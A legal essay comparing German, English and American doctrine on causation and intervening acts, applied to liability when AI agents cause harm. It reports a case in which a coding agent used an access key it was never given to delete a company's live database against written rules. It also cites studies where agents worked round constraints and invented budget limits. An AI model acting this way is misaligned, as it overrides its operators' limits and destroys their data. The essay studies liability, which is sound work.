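The right to rely on others ends when there are concrete signs that they will not do their part. A driver who sees a drunk man swaying at the kerb has to slow down, even though the man ought to stay where he is. In companies the sign is often a report, as in the leather spray case of 1990, where customers had complained of breathing problems and the managing directors decided against a recall. The Federal Court of Justice did not let individual directors use the division of departments as an excuse. Each of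 them had to do what they could once the danger was apparent.

A notice under a chat window that AI can make mistakes gives a deployer no information about a particular agent, and it hardly makes a user's decision an informed one. But anyone who has read a colleague's message that the agent wiped a test database last Tuesday has had a specific warning and can no longer assume that the agent will work properly.

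Writers disagree about whether people may rely on a machine in this way. Some allow it as long as the machine has worked reliably and there have been no manufacturer warnings, press reports of problems or odd behaviour. Others say the principle does not apply to a system that nobody can predict, because they regard such a system as a source of danger.

### When the later act is a crime

Under the older German view, the earlier person was not responsible at all if the later person committed a deliberate crime. Reinhard Frank, who wrote a leading commentary on the Criminal Code in the early twentieth century, argued that nobody may trace the cause of a harm back past a free and deliberate act aimed at it. Lawyers call this the prohibition of recourse. Kızılırmak gives the example of a police officer who comes home and puts his gun on the table. His wife, who has been waiting for a chance to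 kill a neighbour, takes the gun and shoots the neighbour. On Frank's view, the officer did not cause the death.

Few lawyers now accept this as a rule about causation, since the officer's carelessness passes the but-for test. The question is now one of attribution. By default, the earlier person is still not held responsible, because people may normally trust others not to commit crimes. Otherwise nobody could sell axes, knives or matches. Kunovic and colleagues name two exceptions, which apply when the earlier person broke a safety rule meant to prevent other people's offences, or when the crime was typical of the danger the earlier person had created.

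Gun storage rules are the clearest example of that kind of safety rule. In 2009 a teenager in the German town of Winnenden killed fifteen people with a pistol his father had left unlocked. Although the son had acted deliberately, a court in Stuttgart convicted the father of negligent killing. The answer is different for things that are harmless in ordinary use. Kızılırmak warns that a duty to lock up everything a criminal might misuse would make normal life impossible.

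Ordinary sales and services raise a similar problem when the seller can see what the customer plans to do. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not normally responsible for what the buyer does with it. But suppose two men are fighting outside the shop and one of them runs in and asks for a knife. The sale is the same, except that the shopkeeper can see what the knife is for.

The Federal Court of Justice judges everyday help by what the helper knows. If the helper knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime, the help loses its everyday character and the helper is an accomplice. If the helper only thinks a crime is possible, the help is normally not punishable, unless the helper sees such a high risk that he is in effect promoting the plans of someone recognisably intent on crime. The court has applied this rule to bank employees who helped customers move money abroad anonymously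 to evade tax.

That rule applies to people who help knowingly, but a careless helper may still be charged with negligence. Kızılırmak would let the helper rely on the principle of trust until there are concrete signs of a crime, or until the helper's own conduct encourages an offender whose intentions are apparent.

### Using another person as a tool

Sometimes the person who carries out the harmful act is the least responsible person involved. A doctor who wants a patient dead fills a syringe with poison and tells a nurse that it is medicine, and the nurse gives the injection. German law treats the doctor as the killer, because the Criminal Code punishes anyone who commits an offence "through another". The nurse meant to give the injection, but she did not know it was poison, so her act was not free and the doctor controlled it.

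An offender can also use the victim as the tool. In the Sirius case of 1983, the counterpart of the syringe case, a man convinced a young woman that he came from the star Sirius and that she could live on in a new body after her death. She took out life insurance in his favour, got into a bath and dropped a running hairdryer into the water. She survived. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his conviction for attempted murder because his deception had hidden from her that she was about to end her life. In a 2014 decision about a doctor's prescriptions, reported in HRRS, the court stated the general rule that a person who encourages someone else's self-endangerment is the offender only if the other's lack of responsibility puts the encourager in control.

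A person who acts on a mistaken belief can still be to blame. In a case the court decided in 1988, two people had persuaded a gullible police officer that a "cat king" would kill millions unless he sacrificed a particular woman, and he attacked her with a knife. The court found the officer guilty because he could have realised that he was doing wrong. It also found the people who had manipulated him guilty, as offenders behind the offender.

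Perpetration through another requires intent. A company that carelessly misinforms an employee about what an agent will do has not used the employee as a tool, but it may still be guilty of negligence, because the employee's uninformed act does not end its responsibility. The doctrine also applies only when the tool is a person. Someone who deliberately uses an agent to delete a rival's files commits the offence directly, as if they had used an ordinary tool, unless the model's own choice can count as a free act.

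### Four questions for any intervening act

In a criminal case involving an AI agent, a judge can ask four questions about any act that came between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

1. Did a person who can answer for the act choose it without coercion?
2. Did that person understand the danger at least as well as the defendant? If the danger threatened somebody else, did they also mean to do the harm?
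3. Did the defendant have a duty to prevent this kind of act, or concrete signs that it was coming?
4. Did the harm come from the new danger alone, and not from the one the defendant had created?

The defendant's responsibility normally ends if the answer to the third question is no and the answers to the others are yes. If the later act was merely careless, the defendant has to rely on the principle of trust instead.

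In the supplier case, the employee's instruction to tidy the order list fails the second question, because she didn't know that the agent could reach the supplier's records. Suppose instead that she holds a grudge and orders the agent to erase those records. Suppose again that careless deletion were a crime. She acts freely and means the harm, so the case against the product manager depends on the third question. A missing approval step would hardly matter, since she would have clicked "approve". But access limits that keep one firm's staff away from another firm's master records exist partly to stop people like her. If the manager carelessly left those out, her malice does not end his responsibility.

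## How do common-law courts decide the same cases?

Common-law judges also ask first whether a person's act was a factual cause of the harm, and then whether the law should hold that person responsible for it. English lawyers call the second question legal cause, while American lawyers call it proximate cause or scope of liability. Judges ask it in both civil and criminal cases.

The two traditions use the but-for test slightly differently. A German criminal judge asks whether the harm would have happened without the accused's act. The lorry driver who overtook the cyclist is therefore a factual cause of the death, and the judge considers only later whether a careful driver would also have caused it. In a negligence claim, a common-law judge replaces the careless act with a careful one. If the cyclist's family had sued in England, the claim would probably have failed on factual causation,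 because the expert thought the accident would probably have happened even if the driver had left a proper gap.

At the second step, an English civil judge asks whether a careful person could have foreseen that kind of harm, and whether a later event broke the chain of causation. Lawyers call such an event a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act).

### A free act starts a new chain

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives the classic account of when a later act breaks the chain of causation. It starts from how people ordinarily talk about causes, and argues that they stop tracing a harm back when they reach a voluntary human act or an extraordinary coincidence. Under its principle, the first person is normally free of criminal responsibility if a second person intervenes freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts,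 intends to exploit the situation, and is not working with the first. A burglar who finds a door open meets all these conditions, but a nurse who approves a deletion without reading it does not know the facts.

The leading English case is R v Kennedy (No 2). The blog post *Causing trouble* (2007) quotes the agreed facts. In September 1996 Simon Kennedy visited a room in the hostel where he lived. Marco Bosque, who was drinking there, asked him for something to make him sleep. Kennedy warned Bosque to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself, gave the syringe back and died soon afterwards. According to the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Kennedy*, a jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter and of supplying heroin, and he received five years in prison for the manslaughter.

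To convict Kennedy of manslaughter, the prosecution had to prove that he committed a crime that caused the death. Supplying heroin was a crime, but the supply alone had harmed nobody. Using heroin was not a crime in England, so Kennedy could not be an accomplice to Bosque's use of it. The prosecution therefore relied on an 1861 statute that punishes anyone who administers a noxious substance to another person or causes them to take it. In a second appeal, the Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument. According to the summary in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, the court held that if Kennedy handed over the syringe for immediate injection, the jury could find that the two men had administered the drug together.

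The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction in October 2007. Bosque had a choice and knew what he was doing, so he alone administered the heroin. Kennedy had not caused him to take it either, because the criminal law treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. The Lords listed exceptions for the young, people not fully responsible for their actions, and cases of duress, deception and mistake. The Court of Appeal had asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects the drug. The Lords answered "never" where the user is a fully informed and responsible adult, as quoted in a later judgment published by the National Archives.

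The court in the German syringe case also overturned a conviction, but the defendant there had bought only the syringes, whereas Kennedy supplied the heroin and filled the syringe. The German judges held that the man was still a factual cause of the death, but that helping someone to endanger themselves falls outside the homicide offences. The English judges instead held that Kennedy had not caused Bosque to take the drug.

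Both courts drew on the rules about accomplices. The Lords relied on the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who argued that if urging people to act counted as causing their acts, the law would not need a separate category of accomplices.

The Lords also overruled an earlier conviction of a man who had held a belt tight around a user's arm while the user injected himself. German judges would likewise look at who gave the injection. The two traditions also agree that supplying a drug can create a duty to call for help. In R v Evans (2009), a woman gave heroin to her half-sister, who injected it and showed signs of an overdose. The woman did not call an ambulance because she feared getting into trouble, and the Court of Appeal upheld her conviction for gross negligence manslaughter.

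Scottish courts have not fully followed Kennedy. In 2009 they held that a user's deliberate choice does not necessarily break the chain of causation, though it may be a crucial factor. On this point English law is closer to German law than to Scots law.

### When the later act does not end responsibility

The main counter-example is *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). A Welsh company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. A wall around the tank would have contained a spill, but the company had run a pipe to a drum outside the wall to make it easier to draw off oil. The tap had no lock. On 20 March 1995 somebody opened it, and the whole tank emptied into the river. The company had made enemies locally, and a public inquiry about a disputed footpath was due the next day, but the court never found out who opened the tap.

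The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann explained that a judge cannot say what caused an event without knowing which rule applies and its purpose. The pollution offence required no proof of fault, because Parliament wanted to keep rivers clean. Ordinary vandalism is a fact of life, so someone who stores oil by a river still causes the pollution if a vandal opens the tap. A terrorist attack would be extraordinary and would break the chain of causation.

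He did not reject Hart and Honoré's principle for ordinary cases. In an example from his speech, quoted in Law Insider's *scope of risk definition*, a factory owner carelessly leaves out a drum of inflammable vapour. If a workman thinks the drum is empty and throws in a cigarette end, the owner has caused the explosion. If the workman knows what it contains and lights a match, the owner has merely given him the opportunity. In Kennedy the Lords added that *Empress Car* did not set general rules on causation in criminal law. Horder (2024), in *Control over land and criminal pollution*, argues that control over the site explains the company's responsibility better than causation does.

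Civil courts reach a similar result when the defendant had a duty to guard against wrongdoers. In Stansbie v Troman (1948), which a summary of *Empress Car* describes, a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper. A thief came in, and the decorator had to pay for what was stolen. The thief acted freely, but doors are locked to keep thieves out, and a duty to lock them would be useless if every theft excused the person who broke it.

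In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords considered a case about young offenders on a training exercise on an island in Poole Harbour, whose three guards went to bed instead of watching them. Seven of the offenders escaped at night, took a yacht and ran it into another. The government argued that nobody can be liable for what another adult does unless that adult is their employee or agent. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the guards' own carelessness. The theft did not break the chain of causation, because stealing a boat was "the very kind of thing" the guards should have expected. He thought a foreseeable possibility was not enough, since anyone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning but nobody thinks it likely.

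The law later moved away from making everything depend on likelihood. In 1987 the House of Lords considered a fire that intruders had started in an empty cinema owned by the retailer Littlewoods. Neighbours whose buildings burned sued the company and lost, mainly because nobody had told it about earlier break-ins. Lord Goff started from the rule that people need not protect others from third parties, then listed exceptions, including one for someone who has created a source of danger. German judges similarly let people trust others until there are concrete signs of trouble.

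### The American rule

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. Courts often follow them but don't have to. The Restatement (Third) of Torts applies to civil claims, and its relevant volume covers physical and emotional harm.

Under section 29, a person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct tortious, which for negligence means the risks that made it careless. Section 34 applies the same limit when a force of nature or another person's independent act was also a cause, so another person's free choice to act does not by itself end liability. If the risk of theft was part of what made the conduct careless, the careless person remains liable after the theft. Otherwise they are not liable, even if the theft was easy to foresee in hindsight.

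In the Institute's best-known illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because she might have shot someone, but an unloaded gun would have hurt her toe just as much, so he is not liable for the injury. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 29 in 2009, in a case about a couple who had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces in their yard. Weeks later a storm blew part of it onto the road, and a motorist swerved and crashed. The court left a jury to decide whether such a crash was one of the risks that made leaving the pieces there careless.

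Section 29 resembles the second half of the German formula, the realisation of the risk, so closely that it could pass for a translation. The other elements match fairly well too:

- **Disapproved risk.** German judges ask about this as part of attribution. American courts ask it earlier, when they decide whether the defendant was careless, which is the order Frisch recommends.
- **Special knowledge.** Both traditions hold people to what they actually knew if it was more than an average person would have known.
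- **The purpose of the rule.** The German driver who ran a red light and hit someone two junctions later has an American counterpart from 1899. A tree fell on a streetcar that was breaking the speed limit. At a lawful speed it would not have been under the tree, but the Pennsylvania court held that the speeding was irrelevant, because it had not made falling trees any more dangerous. Section 30 of the Restatement now covers such cases.
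- **Free acts.** The German default is that someone else's deliberate crime ends attribution, with exceptions for broken safety rules and typical dangers. The American rule has no default and goes straight to the question behind the exceptions.

Courts in both traditions also have trouble deciding how broadly to describe the risk. Yao reports the argument that nobody can foresee which particular error a model will make, so the resulting harm is never foreseeable. Other scholars answer that the type of error is foreseeable. Courts usually describe harms by type, which favours the second view. Nobody predicted that the agent would delete the timber supplier's master records, but a careful company adds an approval step to prevent mistaken deletions. Yao accepts foreseeability by type as a basis for a duty of care, but objects that it does not settle how a court should divide fault between several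 parties.

### The 7-in-10 case in a civil court

On their theory, German courts would acquit the hospital engineer who left out the nurse's confirmation step, because the step would have stopped only 7 in 10 mistaken deletions. In England or the United States, the patient's family would probably win a civil claim, because they have to show only that the step would more likely than not have saved the patient, and a 70 per cent chance is enough. The court then treats causation as proved and awards full damages, not 70 per cent of them.

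The same rule is harsh on claimants when the probability of causation is below 50 per cent. In Hotson v East Berkshire (1987), a boy fell from a tree and a hospital missed his hip injury. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25 per cent chance of avoiding a permanent disability. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance.

If ten hospitals each left out the step and one patient died at each, all ten would pay in full, including about three whose omission made no difference. If the step stopped only 4 in 10 deletions, none would pay, although it would have saved about four of the patients. Over many cases, hospitals would pay too much in the first situation and too little in the second.

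A judge would also want evidence about this nurse and this deletion, because an average from tests shows little about either. If the ward's records show that she routinely approved deletions within a second, the family's 70 per cent would fall.

English criminal courts are as strict about causation as German ones. In R v Broughton (2020), a man had given his girlfriend a drug at a festival and failed to get help for her. An expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90 per cent. The Court of Appeal quashed his manslaughter conviction because even 90 per cent left a reasonable doubt that help would have saved her. So on the existing test results, the engineer would be acquitted in England too, and Roxin's theory would not help the prosecutor.

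### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded

The taskforce published its final statement on civil liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, after a public consultation (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

The taskforce considers the but-for test of factual cause generally workable, but it is hard to reconstruct what an opaque system would have done with better training or different safeguards. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* describes one version of this problem, in which the evidence once existed or could have existed, but nobody kept it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a court may then draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously if the defendant's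 poor record-keeping caused the gap. Experts can also rerun the system with different inputs or guardrails.

In the other version, scientific evidence can't establish who caused the harm. The standard example is Fairchild (2002), in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. This rule is close to Roxin's risk-increase theory, but English judges confine it to a small group of cases and have not applied it outside personal injury. The taskforce notes that some lawyers argue for extending it.

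The final version adds another route for claimants that was not in the draft. Mishcon de Reya explains that if several careless parties together caused a single harm, and no one contribution was necessary or sufficient, a claimant may succeed by showing that a party "materially contributed to the damage". Suppose three firms carelessly let their agents flood a clinic's server with requests, and any two of them would have crashed it. The server would still have crashed if any one firm's agent had been absent, so none of the firms is liable under the but-for test, but all three can be under the material contribution rule.

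The taskforce distinguishes, on legal cause, between a person misusing an AI system and a system acting on its own. A knife maker is not normally liable for a stabbing, and Freshfields report that the taskforce likewise does not normally hold developers and deployers liable for misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they failed to prevent misuse that they should have prevented. When an AI causes harm by acting autonomously, the taskforce considers the developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

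### Do the traditions differ only in words?

| | German criminal courts | English criminal courts | English and American civil courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Did a disapproved risk become the harm? | Did the act contribute significantly, with no break in the chain? | Would care have prevented the harm, and is it within the scope of liability? |
| Free acts | Normally end attribution | Normally break the chain, but some offences differ | Break the chain in England unless the defendant had a duty to guard against them; no special effect under the Restatement |
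| Foreseeability | Part of creating a disapproved risk | For gross negligence, an obvious risk of death | England asks about the kind of harm; the Restatement asks about the risks that made the conduct careless |
| Proof that care would have helped | Near certainty | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Divided fault | No shares of guilt, but it can affect the sentence | No shares of guilt, but it can affect the sentence | Damages can be reduced or divided |

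Much of the disagreement is about words. The two drug cases have the same outcome, German and English criminal courts demand similar proof, and section 29 could appear in a German textbook. German civil courts don't use objective imputation as such, but they also limit liability by asking what the broken rule was meant to protect. Common-law writers have grown wary of the vocabulary too. *Factual Causation* (2010) notes that appeals to "common sense" causation are extremely rare in the United States and widely criticised in the United Kingdom. Less therefore remains of the ordinary-language method that Hart and Honoré relied on.

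But courts do decide some types of case differently, such as those involving a second accident during treatment. On the usual German view, a gunman is not responsible for his victim's death if the ambulance happens to crash. In 1976 New Hampshire's Supreme Court allowed a claim against a shop where falling panels had injured a customer, who then died when his ambulance driver had a heart attack and crashed. American courts treat the danger of the journey to hospital as part of the danger of being hurt. That view is easier to take in a civil case, where the defendant pays damages rather than going to prison.

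Another case is a deliberate crime that somebody's carelessness made possible. A German court convicted the father of the Winnenden gunman of negligent killing. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted both parents of a school shooter, who had ignored clear warnings about their son, of involuntary manslaughter. An English prosecutor would have to overcome the principle that the Lords called fundamental in Kennedy, and would more likely charge a parent with a firearms offence. England therefore differs here from both Germany and Michigan, although Michigan is also a common-law jurisdiction.

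The traditions also differ on offences that require no fault. Germany has no close equivalent of the *Empress Car* conviction, because a German criminal court must find that a particular person acted intentionally or at least carelessly.

The standard of proof makes a difference in civil cases. A German judge generally has to be convinced that the confirmation step would have saved the patient. If there was a 70 per cent chance that it would have, an English family would win, but a German family would probably lose unless the error was gross enough for the law on medical treatment to shift the burden of proof to the hospital.

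In England, the timber supplier faces a different obstacle before any question of causation arises. English courts might well regard its deleted records as purely economic loss, because data is not a physical thing. HSF Kramer explain that a claimant in negligence can recover such loss only if the defendant had assumed responsibility towards them, and the software company had no dealings with the supplier. Some German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that held it, which would give a supplier with its own server an ordinary claim for damaged property.

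## Can the model's own choice count as a free act?

A defendant with no other person to blame may blame the model. In late April 2026, a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access key for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the backups were stored close enough to be deleted with it. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and afterwards the agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated.

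Most headlines said that an AI had gone rogue. In court, the same phrase becomes the defence that the model did this by itself, so no person or company did it.

### The rogue-agent defence

No human chose the harmful step. PocketOS had forbidden such actions, and there is no sign that anyone at Cursor or Anthropic knew of the key. The software had a goal, met an obstacle and picked a way around it, rather than simply crashing. If a human contractor had broken written rules by using a key he was never given to delete a client's database, most people would blame him before anyone else.

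Experiments support this picture of agents choosing their own means. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, reports fifty trials in which agents faced one failure after another. The agents kept to their objective throughout, and under the tightest constraints some switched programming language or wrote cryptographic code by hand, though nothing in their prompts suggested doing so. In a hundred simulated negotiations, agents invented budget ceilings and cost limits that nobody had given them. These controlled tests can't show how often agents do this at work, but they do show that a person can set an agent's goal without choosing its means.

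The defence also relies on foreseeability. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, so the usual grounds for holding them responsible fail. He called this a responsibility gap. The argument has moral weight in a criminal court, where people are supposed to answer for their own choices.

### Freak event or realised risk?

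In German criminal law, a model's choice does not count as a free act that ends the defendant's responsibility. A free act ends the earlier person's responsibility because the later person can answer for it, as the second attacker does in the frying-pan case. A model can't take the defendant's place in this way, because it has no legal duties to break and no German court can try it. This holds even if the model "chose" in some everyday sense. A child of eight can choose to pull a trigger, but German law does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible, and the adult who left the loaded gun on the table can't use the child's choice as a defence.

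A judge would therefore treat what the model did like any other event between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and ask whether it was a freak event or the risk that made the conduct careless.

Courts usually describe a harm by its type, so it matters little that hardly anyone could have predicted which file the PocketOS agent would open. An agent with too much access that does something destructive to get round an obstacle is a familiar type of accident, and preventing it is one of the main reasons for limiting access and requiring confirmation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, for civil duties of care, published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible steps put such harm within what a deployer knows or ought to know. A German criminal judge, who assesses the danger as of the time of the act, could use the same record. The defence was therefore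 stronger in 2022 than it is now, and each reported incident weakens it further.

Unpredictability can also count against the defendant. In a 2016 article on self-driving cars, the criminal lawyers Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend compared the operator of such a machine to a zoo director who lets a tiger out and then pleads that nobody can control tigers. Someone who knows that a system's behaviour can't be predicted in detail has a reason to restrict it. They still wanted to limit liability for negligence to people who failed to take reasonable precautions, because society has an interest in the machines.

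Freak events do happen. Suppose a small firm lets an agent read a calendar and book meeting rooms. Overnight, the calendar's vendor ships a faulty update that lets every user delete payroll files, and the agent deletes some while clearing old bookings. The loss is not the firm's doing, but the same would be true if a trainee or a ten-line script had deleted the files. The firm therefore does not need a theory about the model's choices to defend itself.

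### The innocent agent, the employee and the defective product

Common-law courts have three older ideas to compare a model with.

The criminal-law doctrine of the innocent agent is the counterpart of the German rule on committing an offence through another. It covers cases where the real offender uses a child or a deceived adult to commit the offence. Comparing a model to an innocent agent stops anyone who deliberately uses it to harm a victim from shifting the blame to it. The comparison helps little in a case like PocketOS, where nobody meant any harm.

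Comparing an AI agent to an employee helps defendants less than it seems to. If a company calls its agent an autonomous digital worker, a claimant can reply that employers are liable for harm their workers cause on the job, sometimes even when the worker, a responsible adult, acted deliberately and against orders. Gervais and Nay build on this rule and on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. They argue that a person who delegates discretion bears the risk of how it is used, so a broader mandate means more exposure to liability.

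Employer liability is hard to apply to a model because it depends on somebody else's wrong, and a model owes no duties, so it commits no wrong in the legal sense. A court would have to extend the rule or pretend that the model had committed a wrong. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also opposes applying agency law directly. It treats that law as a list of harms to avoid, such as agents taking rogue actions or exceeding their authority. Human agents behave partly because they fear dismissal, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, which don't deter software.

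Comparing the model to a product requires no pretence. When a car's brakes fail, nobody argues that the brakes broke the chain of causation. Under the American Restatement on products liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and a confirmation step before deletion looks like such an alternative. But courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service rather than a product, though some judges are moving away from this. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let several claims go ahead against Character Technologies and others over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot. The lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) caution in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the judge dismissed part of the case, did not decide the merits and adopted no general doctrine of artificial intent. Product liability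 would do little for the timber supplier anyway, because it mostly covers injuries and damage to physical property.

### Could the machine itself be guilty?

In 2010 the Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways to apply criminal law to AI. In the first, the AI is an innocent agent and the programmer or user who exploits it is the offender. In the second, a programmer or user is liable for an unintended offence that was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. In the third, the AI itself is liable if it carried out the act and had what the law counts as knowledge or intent. Hallevy also suggested equivalent penalties for AI, with deletion in place of execution and a period out of service in place of prison.

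Hallevy's third model, the most famous, does not help a defendant who blames the machine, because he added the AI's liability to that of the humans without reducing theirs.

In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered whether the law should punish AI and concluded that it should not. They thought punishment could express condemnation on behalf of victims and give owners a reason to take care. They also thought the usual objection, that a machine has no guilty mind, was not decisive, because American law already punishes companies. But they argued that personhood for AI would create its own problems, and that more modest changes, such as new negligence offences, wider civil liability and a designated human who answers for a system, would mostly be enough.

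Gless, Silverman and Weigend reject punishment on more basic grounds. They argue that a penalty is a reproach, which makes sense only for someone who can understand that they did wrong and could have done otherwise. The machines they had in mind could not understand their acts as their own. Gervais and Nay reach a similar result for practical reasons. They reject Hallevy's third model because a system that nobody can punish, deter or shame is a poor target for blame, and the developer or deployer bears the costs anyway.

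### The gap that remains

Matthias thought that society had to choose between giving up learning machines and living with the responsibility gap. Part of the gap is real in criminal law. If everyone at the laboratory, the software company and the customer took the care the law required, and the agent still killed somebody, no one is guilty. The same is true when a careful driver kills a child who runs into the road. Criminal law leaves many deaths unpunished, and most people do not regard that as a defect.

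The result is harder to accept when several people were each a little careless, or when the agent did something that would be a serious crime if a human had done it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI to report on market trends. The AI launches smaller agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user's instruction was lawful and general, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents.

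Gervais and Nay would narrow the gap by focusing on the decision to deploy rather than the moment of harm. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that releases an agent into hospitals or finance, knowing that it works around obstacles, may meet that test even if it did not expect the particular harm. If the company avoided testing so that it would not find this out, a court may infer that it knew. They also suggest narrow endangerment offences, which would punish a reckless release even if nothing went wrong, but accept that broad ones would discourage useful work.

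A civil court faces a smaller problem because it has to find compensation rather than establish guilt. Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund can pay a victim without anyone proving fault, but no such fund exists today to help the timber supplier.

### What three recent frameworks would have a court examine

The following three proposals are all from 2026. None gives AI legal personhood, and all try to use the agent's behaviour as evidence about people.

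Gervais and Nay separate three matters that debates about AI often mix up: whether a system is a legal person, to whom the law attributes its conduct, and how the law manages the risk through insurance and regulation. For attribution they list five factors:

- how far the system acted on its own initiative,
- whether it kept pursuing its goal in the face of obstacles,
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust,
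- whether anyone can reconstruct what it did,
- and how sensitive the setting was.

The stronger these factors are, the more readily a court should treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Lee and colleagues stress that this is not an established legal test. It also addresses a different problem from the one most agent accidents raise. The timber supplier claims that the software company was careless, and it does not need to show that anyone, or anything, intended the deletion. The factors would matter more if the agent had lied to the supplier about the fitter's budget, because a claim for deceit requires intent.

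Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then draw a graph of who influenced whom, from the developer through anyone who adapted the model to the deployer and user, and trace the fault back along it. The third proxy is the most convincing, because a missing approval step reflects a decision that somebody at the software company made. The other two need more care, because a model's ability to predict a harm does not prove that any human predicted it, and an agent may persistently pursue a goal that nobody set.

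Yao classifies the harmful step, not the whole incident. A court would use the log to answer four questions. Did a human set an overall objective? Does a chain of sub-goals and tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step? Was the step within the permissions granted? Did the agent cross a high-risk line without asking, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting an outsider?

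In the supplier case, the employee set an objective, the deletion was a means to it, the permissions allowed it, and nobody had to approve an irreversible step that hurt an outsider. Yao would compare the employee to a client who gives an independent contractor a goal and leaves the method open. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility would fall on whoever built the agent without limits. If the log showed no chain from the user's objective to the harm, as when a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, Yao would apply the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for a "frolic". The user would not be liable, and the developer would face strict product liability.

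Yao and the Stanford authors disagree about the fitter. Gervais and Nay's agency reasoning puts the risk of surprises on a customer who hands out a broad task. Yao's answer is kinder to the customer and probably fairer to the fitter, whose employee didn't know that the agent could reach the supplier's records. But the old rules spare the client and the employer from liability partly because the victim can still sue the contractor or the employee. Here there is no contractor or employee to sue, so Yao has to make the developer or deployer liable instead. That policy is defensible, but it doesn't come from the old cases.

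### How lawmakers and authorities have answered

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a June 2025 analysis of a bill on the subject by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, found no case in which the defence that an AI acted autonomously had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

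California then put the point into its Civil Code with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was at fault. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would exclude all evidence about the AI, and the final wording largely addresses that concern.

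The statute therefore does less than its summary suggests. If the timber supplier sued in California, the software company could not plead that the agent had acted by itself. It could still plead that nobody could have foreseen such a mistake, that the fitter's employee was careless, or that the supplier should have kept a backup. Much of the evidence for these defences would be the same as for the barred one. The supplier would still have to prove its case, and the statute neither creates strict liability nor applies to criminal trials. It does require the defendant to argue about what people could foresee and prevent, and a German judge would direct the defendant to the same questions.

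Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has gone further, though his remarks are not law. According to Brinsa, he told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. PocketOS is a counter-example, since the agent there broke its written rules. But it used only the access people had given it, which is a better reason for Ferguson's conclusion than the one he gave. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that he told lawmakers in April that the agency should not become a general AI regulator.

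The most detailed judicial answer concerns search summaries, not agents. Google's AI Overviews had told users that two publishing companies were known for subscription traps and dubious practices. On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The judges replied that the overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the firms named in the overview. They held that the statements were Google's own because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. They also rejected the argument that users could check the links. They noted that if Google were not responsible, the publishers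 might have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

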